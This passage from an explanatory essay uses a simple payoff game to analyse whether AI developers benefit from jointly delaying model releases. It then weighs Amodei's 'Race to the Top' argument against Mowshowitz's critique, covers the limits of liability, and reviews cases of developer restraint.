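Now A should wait if B waits, since 6 is better than 5, but should still release if B releases. A joint promise becomes useful because each company only has to believe the other will keep it. If the costs were more than 3 points, each would do better by waiting whatever its rival did.

Companies outside the agreement also matter. If a competitor is certain to release, releasing is again the better choice for A, even with a 2-point penalty.

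Repeated releases can also help. With the original numbers, A gains 1 point by breaking a promise once. If B responds by never waiting again, A loses 3 points in every later round. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if A values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. But this works only if B can see the breach, which is difficult when it happens inside A's offices. It also fails if A thinks one model could give it a permanent lead.

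Amodei believes the market already rewards caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that other companies then become "much more interested" in that practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

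Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy. Anthropic encourages rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards more powerful AI, and Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still badly inadequate. Recruits may also name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is useful but insufficient. Amodei wants regulation as well as a rule that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits would not make it as careful as the danger warrants.

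Developers have sometimes shown restraint despite competition, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. But in both cases waiting probably hurt the developer less than it does in the invented table. Anthropic had an unusually strong model in April, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it cancelled its successor. None of the cases clearly shows a developer holding back its best model while less careful rivals overtook it.
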